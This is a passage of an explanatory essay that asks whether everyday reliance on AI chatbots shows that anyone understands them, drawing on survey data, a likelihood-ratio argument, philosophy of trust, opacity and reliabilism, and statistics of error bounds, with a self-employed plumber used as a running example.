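# Does everyday reliance on AI show that it is understood?

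## The inference from use to understanding

The inference from use to understanding is the everyday argument that somebody must understand how artificial intelligence (AI) works, because people depend on it all day. A common reply is that people have long depended on medicines and machines that nobody could explain, and that AI may be another. If the inference is sound, the popularity of AI tools is some reassurance about them. Otherwise, every office could be using a tool whose answers nobody can explain.

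The premise that many people rely on AI is well supported. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use AI chatbots (programs that answer questions in ordinary language), up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter of adults use one daily, and one in five gets medical advice from one. Many people also encounter AI without opening a chatbot, since 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

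The conclusion is vaguer and often unstated. A forum post, *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, suggests that much of the public's ease with AI rests on an unexamined assurance that "someone understands how it works and why it can’t go catastrophically wrong". The post is based on impressions from conversations and online discussions, not hard data. Some commenters thought the public's beliefs were less definite than this. One wrote that many people see a computer or a car as a magic box, and it never occurs to them that it has parts one could understand.

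### Who is supposed to understand

A self-employed plumber might ask a chatbot a tax question every week, such as whether his van counts as a business expense or how long to keep receipts. If his habit shows that somebody understands the chatbot, that could be the plumber himself, an expert who had no part in building it, perhaps an academic, or the engineers at the company that made it. It could also be society as a whole, which is roughly what most people would say about an airliner. In that case, the knowledge is spread over engineers, testers, regulators and researchers, and it adds up to understanding although no one person has all of it.

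These are four separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. If the developers understand the chatbot, then some expert does, but the plumber may still not understand it, and we can't infer from his ignorance whether the engineers do.

Many arguments about AI conflate them. In a June 2026 blog essay, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser applied the idea of opacity to the models behind chatbots. A process is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant steps. One reader asked whether cars, televisions, X-ray machines and pasteurised milk were opaque too, since he did not know how any of them worked. Another replied that what matters is whether the relevant experts can work back from a failure to its cause, not whether a layman can, and that experts generally can with a broken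 bicycle or a spoiled batch of milk.

Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the agent responsible for the decision, so whether something is opaque varies with the circumstances. That seems right, and it resolves most of the disagreement, since a gearbox can be opaque to the driver and transparent to the mechanic. But Schliesser makes a stronger claim about language models, which is that at present neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output as they happen, and it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards. If that is correct, no one understands a chatbot the way a mechanic understands a gearbox, and the claims about experts and developers are doubtful, as is the claim about the plumber.

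### Reliance, trust and two kinds of understanding

Reliance is acting on a system's output. When the plumber enters the deduction that the chatbot recommended, he relies on it, whatever he feels or knows. Trust is an attitude. He trusts the chatbot if he expects it to perform well and is willing to depend on it. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, but other factors also play a part. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it. The plumber may trust the chatbot but be too busy to open it, or distrust it but use it anyway because the return is due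 at midnight and his accountant is not answering. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, also allow that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses. It is how well the chatbot actually performs the task, here the share of tax questions it gets right. The plumber cannot see that share and knows only the successes and failures he has observed. These may be few, since a wrong deduction comes to light only if the tax office checks it.

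Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's performance. A good overall match can hide mistakes in individual cases. Suppose that over 50 weeks the chatbot answers 45 questions correctly, and the plumber follows its advice 45 times. The totals match, but he may have followed all five wrong answers, which is over-reliance, and rejected five correct ones, which is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

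Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adopts a condition from older automation research that trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the plumber's confidence comes from the chatbot's polite tone, it may happen to fit this year's version, but it won't fall when next year's version gets worse.

None of these terms refers to understanding, which philosophers commonly treat as a grasp of what depends on what. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* illustrates two forms of it with an alarm clock. The clock beeps because a circuit closes between a power source and a buzzer (mechanistic), and it beeps to wake its owner (functional). Someone who knows only the purpose and the buttons can still predict the noise. For the plumber, functional understanding means knowing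 what the chatbot is for, what it tends to do and how to get results from it. He has learned, for example, that it does better when he states the country and the tax year.

Explanatory understanding means knowing why the chatbot behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it would do under different conditions. He could then say why the chatbot gave the wrong threshold last week, and whether an employee asking the same question would have got the same figure. An explanation of this kind is mechanistic if it cites inner parts and processes, like the circuit in the clock.

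Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that an appeal to function does explain something, and even makes a causal claim, such as that the clock beeps because somebody designed it to. But a prediction from function assumes that the thing works as designed, so it is least useful when the thing misbehaves. The chatbot can also explain things itself. It may give the plumber an excellent explanation of why tools are deductible, but this helps him understand the tax rule, not the process that produced the explanation.

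### How developers make a language model

It is safer to assume that an alarm clock works as designed than that a chatbot does, because of how developers make the large language model at the chatbot's core. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of simple units with adjustable connections between them. Developers first gather and clean an enormous body of text. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in the text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to make the actual continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and leaves the weights holding patterns of grammar, fact and style, including those of tax advice. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by supplying examples of good answers and rewarding outputs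 that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. They then build the product around the model, adding a chat window, filters and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which sets out these stages, contrasts them with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. Developers choose the data, the objective and the rewards, but not the billions of weights, and nobody wrote instructions for answering the plumber's question. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

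If conventional tax software applies the wrong threshold, a programmer can find the line that contains the threshold and correct it. A commenter on the forum post quoted above sorted things people have engineered by whether questions like "why is it doing that?" have straightforward answers. The commenter judged that they do for aircraft, bridges and hand-written software, but not for plant varieties, most drugs or trained models.

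### When use is evidence

Reliance is evidence of understanding only if people who understand a tool are more likely to rely on it than people who do not. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between those two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 10% of adults have explanatory understanding of chatbots, that 90% of those who understand would use one daily, and that 80% of those who do not would use one daily too. Among 1,000 adults, 100 understand, and 90 of these are daily users. The other 900 supply 720 daily users. Of the 810 daily users in all, 90 understand, which is 11%. Learning that somebody uses a chatbot every day has moved the estimate from 10% to 11%. In symbols, with U for understanding and R for reliance:

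P(U | R) = P(R | U) × P(U) / [P(R | U) × P(U) + P(R | not U) × P(not U)] = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) ≈ 0.11

Raising the 90% would barely help, since the answer would still be only 12% if everyone who understood chatbots used them daily. The 80% matters much more. If it were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, daily use would raise the estimate to 50%. Some activities do work that way. A person who reads a Finnish newspaper every morning almost certainly knows Finnish, because hardly anyone else would bother. But a chatbot accepts questions in the user's own words, so using one takes very little understanding of it.

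Repeated use doesn't strengthen the evidence either. The plumber who asked AI questions for fifty weeks probably kept coming back for the same reason, so those weeks are not fifty independent tests of his understanding.

So the inference must assume that people who know more about AI are much keener to use it. Most people seem to believe at least that they are keener. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups whether knowing more about AI and algorithms goes with wanting to use AI more, wanting to use it less, or neither.

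| Group | Number asked | Expect them to be keener | Expect them to be less keen | Expect no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X users | 63 | 66.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| LinkedIn users | 30 | 73.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| Business students | 38 | 73.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Online survey panel | 301 | 63.8% | 17.3% | 18.9% |

Three of the groups are small, but the majority in each group made the same forecast. The researchers also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target for new AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI. The polls covered only the direction of the link, not its size. Even if people who know more about AI do use it more, the rates could be 90% and 80%. Tully and colleagues' studies mostly found the opposite of the forecast.

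Data from one of those studies suggest roughly what a real ratio might be. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the answers of 401 online workers who had taken a 17-question test of AI knowledge and reported which AI tools they had used in the past six months. With other characteristics held at their averages, the estimated chance of having used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT was 73% for people far below the average score and 65% for people far above it, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. In the example above, that ratio would lower a 10% estimate to 9%.

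The difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it depended on the choice of controls. With the original study's controls, people who knew more about AI used writing assistants significantly less often, but whether they were also less likely to have ever used one remained uncertain. Doing well on a quiz about AI also falls far short of explanatory understanding of a model. Still, none of these versions gives a ratio well above 1, which the inference requires.

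### What else makes people rely on a tool

The 80% in the worked example is invented but plausible, because many things besides understanding lead people to use a tool. The obvious one is that the tool is useful. The plumber gets a readable answer in seconds, and it is often right. After a few months he asks out of habit, and it feels normal because other plumbers do the same. A mistake also does him little harm, or harms him only later. A wrong answer about keeping receipts, for example, may never matter. Lee and See add the operator's workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation, all of which change how much people rely on a machine even when their trust in it stays the same.

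People also use AI because their employers expect or require it. According to the Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*, 42% of tech workers in one survey said that their direct manager expected them to use AI in daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier. Google has begun to count AI use in some engineers' performance reviews, and a marketing company called Conductor scores every employee's AI competence from one to five. Some workplaces require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Where use is required, people who understand the tool and people who do not will use it at nearly the same rate, so the likelihood ratio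 is close to 1 and their use is almost no evidence that they understand it.

People may even rely more on the source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as more knowledgeable than AI and trusted them more, yet turned to AI more often because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously. The Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* argues that trust depends on predictability, and that people have no good basis for trusting AI because it is neither explainable nor predictable. Even if the essay is right and trust does require understanding, use would still be poor evidence of understanding, because the students' use of AI did not indicate high trust.

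The same calculation applies to the claims about experts, developers and society as to the claim about the user, but with a different comparison. For developers, it compares how likely today's level of use would be if they could explain their models with how likely it would be if they could not. The plumber sees the same screen and the same answer in both cases. His behaviour can be evidence of the engineers' knowledge only if something connects the two. For instance, regulators might keep unexplained products off the market, or unexplained products might fail so often that customers leave.

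In aviation, use is connected to understanding. Schliesser describes how aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash, and how investigators reassemble the wreckage. Even a factor they cannot rule out may justify a new safeguard. Widespread air travel is therefore some indirect evidence that people understand aircraft. The connection has been looser in medicine, where aspirin and lithium came into wide use before anyone could explain how they worked.

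Schliesser saw no equivalent of the flight recorder for language models, and no sign of institutions that would manage the side effects of their rapid spread. A reader objected that developers can at least test a model on questions with known answers that were absent from its training data. They can, and a model that did badly would presumably lose customers, which ties use to performance. But an engineer who watches a model pass the test may know no more than the plumber about why it passed.

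## Philosophical arguments about trust without understanding

The plumber could defend his habit by saying that anyone who uses a chatbot well already understands it. Or he could admit that he does not understand it and say that he does not need to, since people often have good reason to trust things they do not understand. Philosophers developed versions of both replies before chatbots existed, and the second has held up better.

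### Skill as understanding

Understanding something takes more than a true belief about it. A student can memorise the sentence that a gas exerts more pressure when it is hotter and have no idea how to use it. For this reason, several philosophers have tied understanding to abilities. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning one they have the skills to use. One sign of those skills is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. For example, physicists who picture a gas as a swarm of molecules can tell at once that heating it in a sealed vessel will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better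 at It* (2026), Heidari and Mohseni also tie understanding to what people can do, specifically explaining, predicting and contesting claims about the world.

A practised chatbot user seems to show the same sign. After fifty weeks, the plumber knows roughly what answer he will get before he presses enter. He expects a general answer if he leaves out the country, and a reassuring opening paragraph if he says he is worried about a penalty.

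Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) gives a reason to take such predictions seriously. It distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to predict from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. The design stance is to ignore the make-up and assume that the thing will do what its designers meant it to do, as people do when they predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. This is the only practical strategy against a chess computer, because nobody can trace the circuits, or even the program, in time to make a move. The human player instead asks what a good opponent who wanted to win would do.

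Dennett held that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour if it reliably yields predictions that nobody could get another way. People use the same strategy on one another. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that functional understanding also counts as understanding. The best case that the plumber understands the chatbot is therefore that he grasps a real pattern in what it does and can use it to get results. He is no worse off than with his accountant, whose behaviour he also predicts without inspecting any neurons.

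This argument succeeds as a case for functional understanding, but it is hard to extend further. De Regt's physicists are skilled at using a theory, so they can explain why the pressure rises and say what would happen if the vessel could expand. The plumber has expectations but no theory behind them. Dennett's shortcuts also fail when the thing breaks down. In his example of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, only the physical stance is useful. The design stance is even weaker for a language model, since nobody designed its particular answers. The intentional stance works well as long as the chatbot behaves like a competent adviser, but it doesn't help predict when the chatbot will stop doing so.

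Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) offers a more exact test, listing six things that people can do if they understand why something is so. They can follow someone else's explanation of the fact and give it in their own words. They can infer the fact from the reason for it, and the reason from the fact. They can also make both inferences in a slightly changed case, where the fact and the reason are new. The changed cases matter most, because a person who has only memorized the explanation will fail on them.

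Suppose the chatbot gave the plumber last year's mileage rate because it answered from its training text and did not search the web. Suppose it also said his van lease was deductible when he phrased the question one way, and not deductible when he phrased it another way.

| Ability on Hills's list | The old mileage rate | The answer that changed with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Yes | Only if somebody can supply one |
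| Explain it in his own words | Yes | No |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Yes: no search, so probably an old rate | No |
| Infer a new fact in a changed case | Yes: he expects old figures for pensions too | No: he can't say what a third wording would do |
| Find the reason for the fact | Usually | He can only guess |
| Find the reason in a changed case | Often | He can only guess |

An experienced user understands some things about his chatbot, but they tend to be facts about the product that would fit in a sentence of the manual. He does not understand how the network handles a particular question, which is where he would most like to know whether the answer is right.

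Many craftsmen understand their materials well enough to cope with changed cases, even if they can't explain them. This answers the possible objection that Hills's list favours people who are good at explaining. For example, when a heating system keeps losing pressure, the plumber can work out where the water is going and what would happen if he closed one valve and left another open, even in an unfamiliar house. He doesn't understand the chatbot nearly this well, even after weeks of using it.

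### Experts whose reasons others cannot check

Hills also holds that a person can know why something is so on an expert's word, without understanding why. Most people's knowledge of most subjects is like this, and the other defence of the plumber starts from this fact. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He asks whether such beliefs can be rational.

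Hardwig answers with an example in which person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B then has a good reason to believe the claim too, although a peculiar one. It is evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, but not evidence for the claim itself, since the case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A.

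Hardwig thinks this holds even if B could never become competent to do the inquiry, cannot judge A's evidence and would not understand it if A laid it out. He gives the example of relativity, which he believes even though his struggles with first-year calculus suggest that he might never be able to follow the evidence. If such beliefs were irrational, then members of a society would become less rational as its knowledge grew, which is absurd, because each of them could check a smaller share of it.

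Hardwig answers the objection that responsible people should think for themselves by arguing that they can do so on any subject they choose, but not on every subject, and that someone who tried would end up with crude and untested opinions. A layman can't avoid depending on experts by checking up on them, either. He may catch an obvious quack, but beyond that he has to ask other experts.

If Hardwig is right, it is too much to demand that the plumber understand his chatbot before he trusts it. He could not reconstruct his accountant's reasoning either. But Hardwig requires a chain of deference, however long, to end with somebody who has the evidence. A tax inspector may have evidence that the plumber's van lease is deductible, but the chatbot's statement to that effect is not the inspector's testimony. The engineers have evidence about their model's test scores, but none about the lease.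 At most, the plumber can conclude from Hardwig's argument that the chatbot usually gets such questions right, provided that somebody competent has tested it. He needs a further argument to conclude that it is right about his lease.

### Opacity and the reliabilist answer

Philosophers of computing developed that argument in response to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations and whose idea of opacity Schliesser applied to chatbots. By Humphreys's exact definition, a process is opaque to a person who does not now know all the steps that matter to whether the result is justified, though the person may still learn them later. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. Boge describes a third level, proposed with Paul Grünke, at which nobody at all can know them all.

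According to Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, knowing the elements would require a person to have access to every step and be able to survey the steps, which means checking them all in a finite time. A programmer who knows the hardware thoroughly can do this for a program that prints "hello world", but it would take far too long for a large simulation. Humphreys attributed the problem to speed, and thought that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step.

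That diagnosis fits a language model badly, because someone could survey every step of the model's computation without understanding why it behaves as it does. A very patient person could in principle follow every multiplication that produced the plumber's answer and find each one correct. They might still have no idea why the answer was wrong, because the steps are arithmetic and aren't labeled with what they contribute.

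If scientists are justified in believing a result only after examining the steps that led to it, they are not justified in believing most of what their computers produce. Durán and Formanek try to avoid this sceptical conclusion with computational reliabilism, which starts from a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from a bad one, makes another good cup likely, even if the customer doesn't know how the machine works.

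Durán and Formanek treat a computer simulation as the process that produces a belief. On their account, a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if the person holds it because of that simulation and the simulation is reliable.

Goldman's version of reliabilism would set too low a standard on its own, because it requires only that the process be reliable, even if the believer has no reason to think so. Durán and Formanek therefore also require researchers who call a simulation reliable to be able to give reasons, and the sources of those reasons must be reliable too. This starts a chain of justification, and they admit that they can't say where it ends.

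Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence. The strongest is testing. Verification shows that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation shows that its results match measurements of the real world. The next is robustness, which researchers examine by building several different models of the same thing and checking where their results agree. Durán and Formanek use the example of two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The population model had 5–10% more people infected, which the modellers could explain by its assumption that people mix evenly.

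The history of the techniques used to build the simulation also counts, including their failures, though how much a run of successes can prove is a separate statistical question. The last consideration is the judgement of experts, who choose the assumptions and know what range of results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak on its own, because experts have their quirks, but they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

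*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) uses a 2016 study to show that a high score on one of these tests is not enough to justify trust. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. To rule out a fluke, they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48%, as it should have. The network did well by ordinary technical standards, but Durán denies that anyone could justifiably call a person a criminal based on its output. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, none of which the network took into account.

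Durán therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: whether a system properly incorporates the concepts and theories of its field, and whether its results survive replication and debate among people competent to judge them. He counts a system as reliable if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a good record alone is not enough.

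In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the same reasoning to people who work with AI. If a doctor and a diagnostic system have done better together than either did alone, this is some evidence that their joint method is reliable. But this comparison can only be made once the right answers are known, so the doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow their own judgment or the system's output for today's patient.

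### What the user has to know

The plumber has almost none of this evidence. He has not seen the test results and cannot know which experts reviewed them. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that his position matters because the whole process that ends in a person's belief has to be reliable. They discuss a rescue robot that helps police search a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take that as beyond doubt, while a developer who knows the software's limits stays cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. The developers also designed the robot's radiation map for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. An officer who does not know this may form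 false beliefs even when the map works as intended.

So the officer still needs some understanding, but only of the functional kind. They have to know what the map is for and where it fails, but not how the software computes it.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes, so a system could be reliable enough to choose a film but not to clear a building. Since most users can't judge any of this, Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify such systems by testing them against public standards. These institutions would need a description of each system's main components, the problems its developers foresee and what the developers have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilism still requires some transparency.

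A certifier would also repair Hardwig's chain. If a certifier had tested the chatbot on the tax questions of self-employed tradesmen, the plumber could defer to people who had the evidence, though it would be evidence about how often the answers are right, not about his lease. His own fifty weeks of use would add little, as would the use of millions of others unless somebody had checked the answers they got.

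In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects as too simple the view that users should put their own judgement aside completely when an AI system is right more often than they are. On that view, mixing in their own opinion would only lower their accuracy. But the system may have missed something the user knows, and it gives fewer signs than a human expert does when a case is beyond its competence. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict also has nothing to fall back on if the verdict is wrong.

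Lange instead proposes that users defer to the system by default and hold back in four situations: when the question lies outside the system's validated area, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, and when the user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider. The plumber may remember, for example, that he also drives the van to football on Sundays and never told the system. These rules are sensible, but a user must know a lot to follow them, because he can't tell that a question lies outside the validated area unless he knows what that area is.

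### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys came to favour a form of reliabilism, but he saw a difficulty in it. If a police face recognition system with a flawless history places an innocent person at the scene of a crime, that one mistake hardly changes its success rate. Humphreys thought the mistake could still be bad enough that the system should no longer be called reliable, because the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number.

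Durán (2025) takes the objection seriously in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* and illustrates it with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software attempted to store a number for horizontal velocity in a memory slot too small to hold it. The engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

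Durán answers that such errors happen when a sign of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. On Ariane 5, the missing sign was a formal check of the reused module. People who attend to all the signs can therefore suspend or revise their confidence before a failure occurs, for reasons unrelated to the error rate.

This works well for Ariane because the investigators could trace the failure to the conversion of a particular number. It is less convincing for trained networks. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning fails, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment. It is then hard to know which sign of reliability was missing, and so what else to distrust. The plumber can use a success rate to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer, but somebody has to understand the cause of an error to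 say where the next one is likely to be.

### Whether someone has to answer for the system

Reliabilists treat trust as a matter of expected performance. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, uses the word in a narrower, moral sense, which differs from reliance because trust can be betrayed and not only disappointed. In this sense nobody can trust a chatbot or a bridge, although people who cross a bridge rely on it and trust its engineers.

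Scientists depend on colleagues whose results they cannot check. Koskinen argues that this is acceptable because those colleagues can be held responsible for careless or dishonest work. Similarly, a biologist may not know how a microscope works, but somebody does and can vouch for it. When an AI system is opaque even to its developers, nobody can take responsibility for it based on a full understanding of how it works. Without such an accountable person, scientists rely on the system blindly. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use such systems, but she objects that they leave out trust in the moral sense, and with it the question of who is responsible.

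One of her examples is a small, round, psychedelic-looking sticker that researchers designed in 2018. It made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster almost regardless of what else was in it, and it was not entirely clear why. If a human colleague began to see toasters everywhere, the rest of the laboratory would soon point it out, but a subtler error of the same kind could go unnoticed.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with a counterexample, AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists rely on it although nobody can follow its inner workings. Ortmann argues that this is acceptable because researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and because those researchers are themselves trustworthy. There is still a chain of accountable people, since the testers vouch for how well the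 system performs, even though they don't explain why.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from AlphaFold. It sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that bare predictions are scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third.

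In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) disputes a different part of Koskinen's argument, holding that developers can be responsible for what their systems do even when they cannot see how those systems work internally. This is surely right about blame, since otherwise a company could escape responsibility by building something it did not understand. Peters adds that purely human research never eliminates uncertainty about its conclusions either.

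Ortmann's reply seems strong enough for AlphaFold, because biologists can compare a predicted shape with one measured in a laboratory, and the task stays the same from one protein to the next. A chatbot is a harder case because it answers questions on subjects as different as van leases, chest pains and divorce, and testing it on one does not show that it is reliable on the others. Koskinen also makes a point that accuracy tests do not address. Instruments have value judgements built into them, such as how to weigh a false alarm against a missed case, and in a trained network nobody may have made those judgements. For example, a chatbot may give bold or cautious advice about grey areas of tax law without anyone having decided that it should.

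### Trusting people without knowing their neurons

Koskinen notes that some philosophers have argued that calls for transparency in automated decisions hold AI to a standard no human decision-maker could meet. An accountant, for example, cannot report what her neurons did when she decided that a lease was deductible.

She answers that in science a claim does not rest on what happened in anybody's head. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but colleagues will accept it only for reasons they can examine. Historians likewise do not simply believe recollections, because they know how memory fails. People are trustworthy because they can give reasons whose validity does not depend on the mental process that produced them. The accountant can point to the relevant paragraph of tax law. If she is wrong, someone can show her where, and she can lose clients or her licence. An image classifier that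 labels a scan as cancerous gives only the label, so trust in that label has to rest entirely on the opaque process that produced it.

Koskinen makes an exception for scientists who use AI only to come up with a hypothesis and then justify it by other means, since the opacity then does no harm. Similarly, if the chatbot points the plumber to a page of official guidance and he reads it, his belief now rests on the guidance rather than on the network.

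This exception covers more cases now than it may have seemed to in 2023, when Koskinen was writing mainly about simulations and image classifiers. Chatbots give reasons, and in mathematics some AI systems produce proofs that another program can check line by line. When the reasons are public and somebody checks them, the comparison with the accountant is fair, and not understanding the network matters about as much as not understanding the accountant's neurons. But many people ask a chatbot precisely so that they don't have to check the reasons themselves.

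Answering for a claim also takes more than giving reasons. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems stake no reputation on what they produce and face no professional sanctions, although their developers can be held to account. They think this could change. If AI systems could one day take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their work, it would be hard to deny them the same standing.

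### The oracle

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why its answers are right. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein. They think people would use its answers, and should. But people would then have a lot of knowledge and little understanding, since nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or continue the work if the oracle disappeared.

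The example leads to their reply to Hardwig's line of argument. They say depending on a human expert is acceptable because there is still someone who understands, whom others can question and contradict. If no human understands an AI system's output, depending on it leaves a gap in what the community understands. They concede to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but insist that science also aims at understanding.

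Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in the past, other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually had the understanding that these scientists lacked. Even the 1977 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which checked more cases than any person could survey, followed a strategy that humans had designed and could explain. An AI system, by contrast, can take over a task, including the checking, without any human having the understanding that used to go with it.

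The oracle's users lack an explanation of the vaccine, and Heidari and Mohseni care mostly about gaps of that kind. Not knowing how the oracle itself works is a separate gap, and either can occur without the other. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with machine-checkable proofs. A mathematician who studies one of these proofs may learn exactly why the theorem is true and still know nothing about the network that found it. Until someone understands why the theorem is true, Heidari and Mohseni would label the result "verified" but not yet "understood". They want papers to carry such labels and researchers to work first on the findings whose failure would do the most harm.

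Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting understanding: it is valuable in itself, it lets people foresee and correct failures, and a society without it cannot really decide its own course. Because the oracle never fails, it tests only the first and third reasons, and a reader who cares only about right answers may well see no problem with it. Real systems can fail, so the practical reason applies even to that reader. A system that outperforms human researchers may not stay accurate in a new field, and Heidari and Mohseni argue that a check on this must not rest entirely on the systems being examined. Reliabilists have reason to agree, because someone has to decide whether a test covers the right cases. Nobody did that when engineers moved a working module from one rocket to another.

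## What a record of past success can and cannot show

Suppose the plumber has now asked his chatbot 200 questions and every answer was right. This gives him good reason to expect the next answer to be right, even if he knows nothing about neural networks. A short calculation shows how strong that reason is, but its assumptions often fail for chatbots.

### The rule of three

If the chatbot gets a fixed share p of questions wrong, and each question is an independent test, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time would answer 200 questions without a mistake about once in 28,000 attempts, so the plumber can dismiss an error rate that high. But a chatbot that was wrong 1% of the time would do so in 13% of attempts, which is not surprising.

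Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They rule out a failure rate if a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 200 uses without a mistake is 1.5%, or one wrong answer in 67. A single mistake among the 200 would raise it to about 2.4%. After 1,000 uses without a mistake, the bound is 0.3%, and making it ten times smaller always takes the plumber ten times as many such uses. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, even zero, but the record alone can't show that.

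### The odds of another clean run

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how much testing can show about software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls. They considered the best possible result, a test of length t₀ with no failures, and calculated the chance that the program would then run for a further time t without failing.

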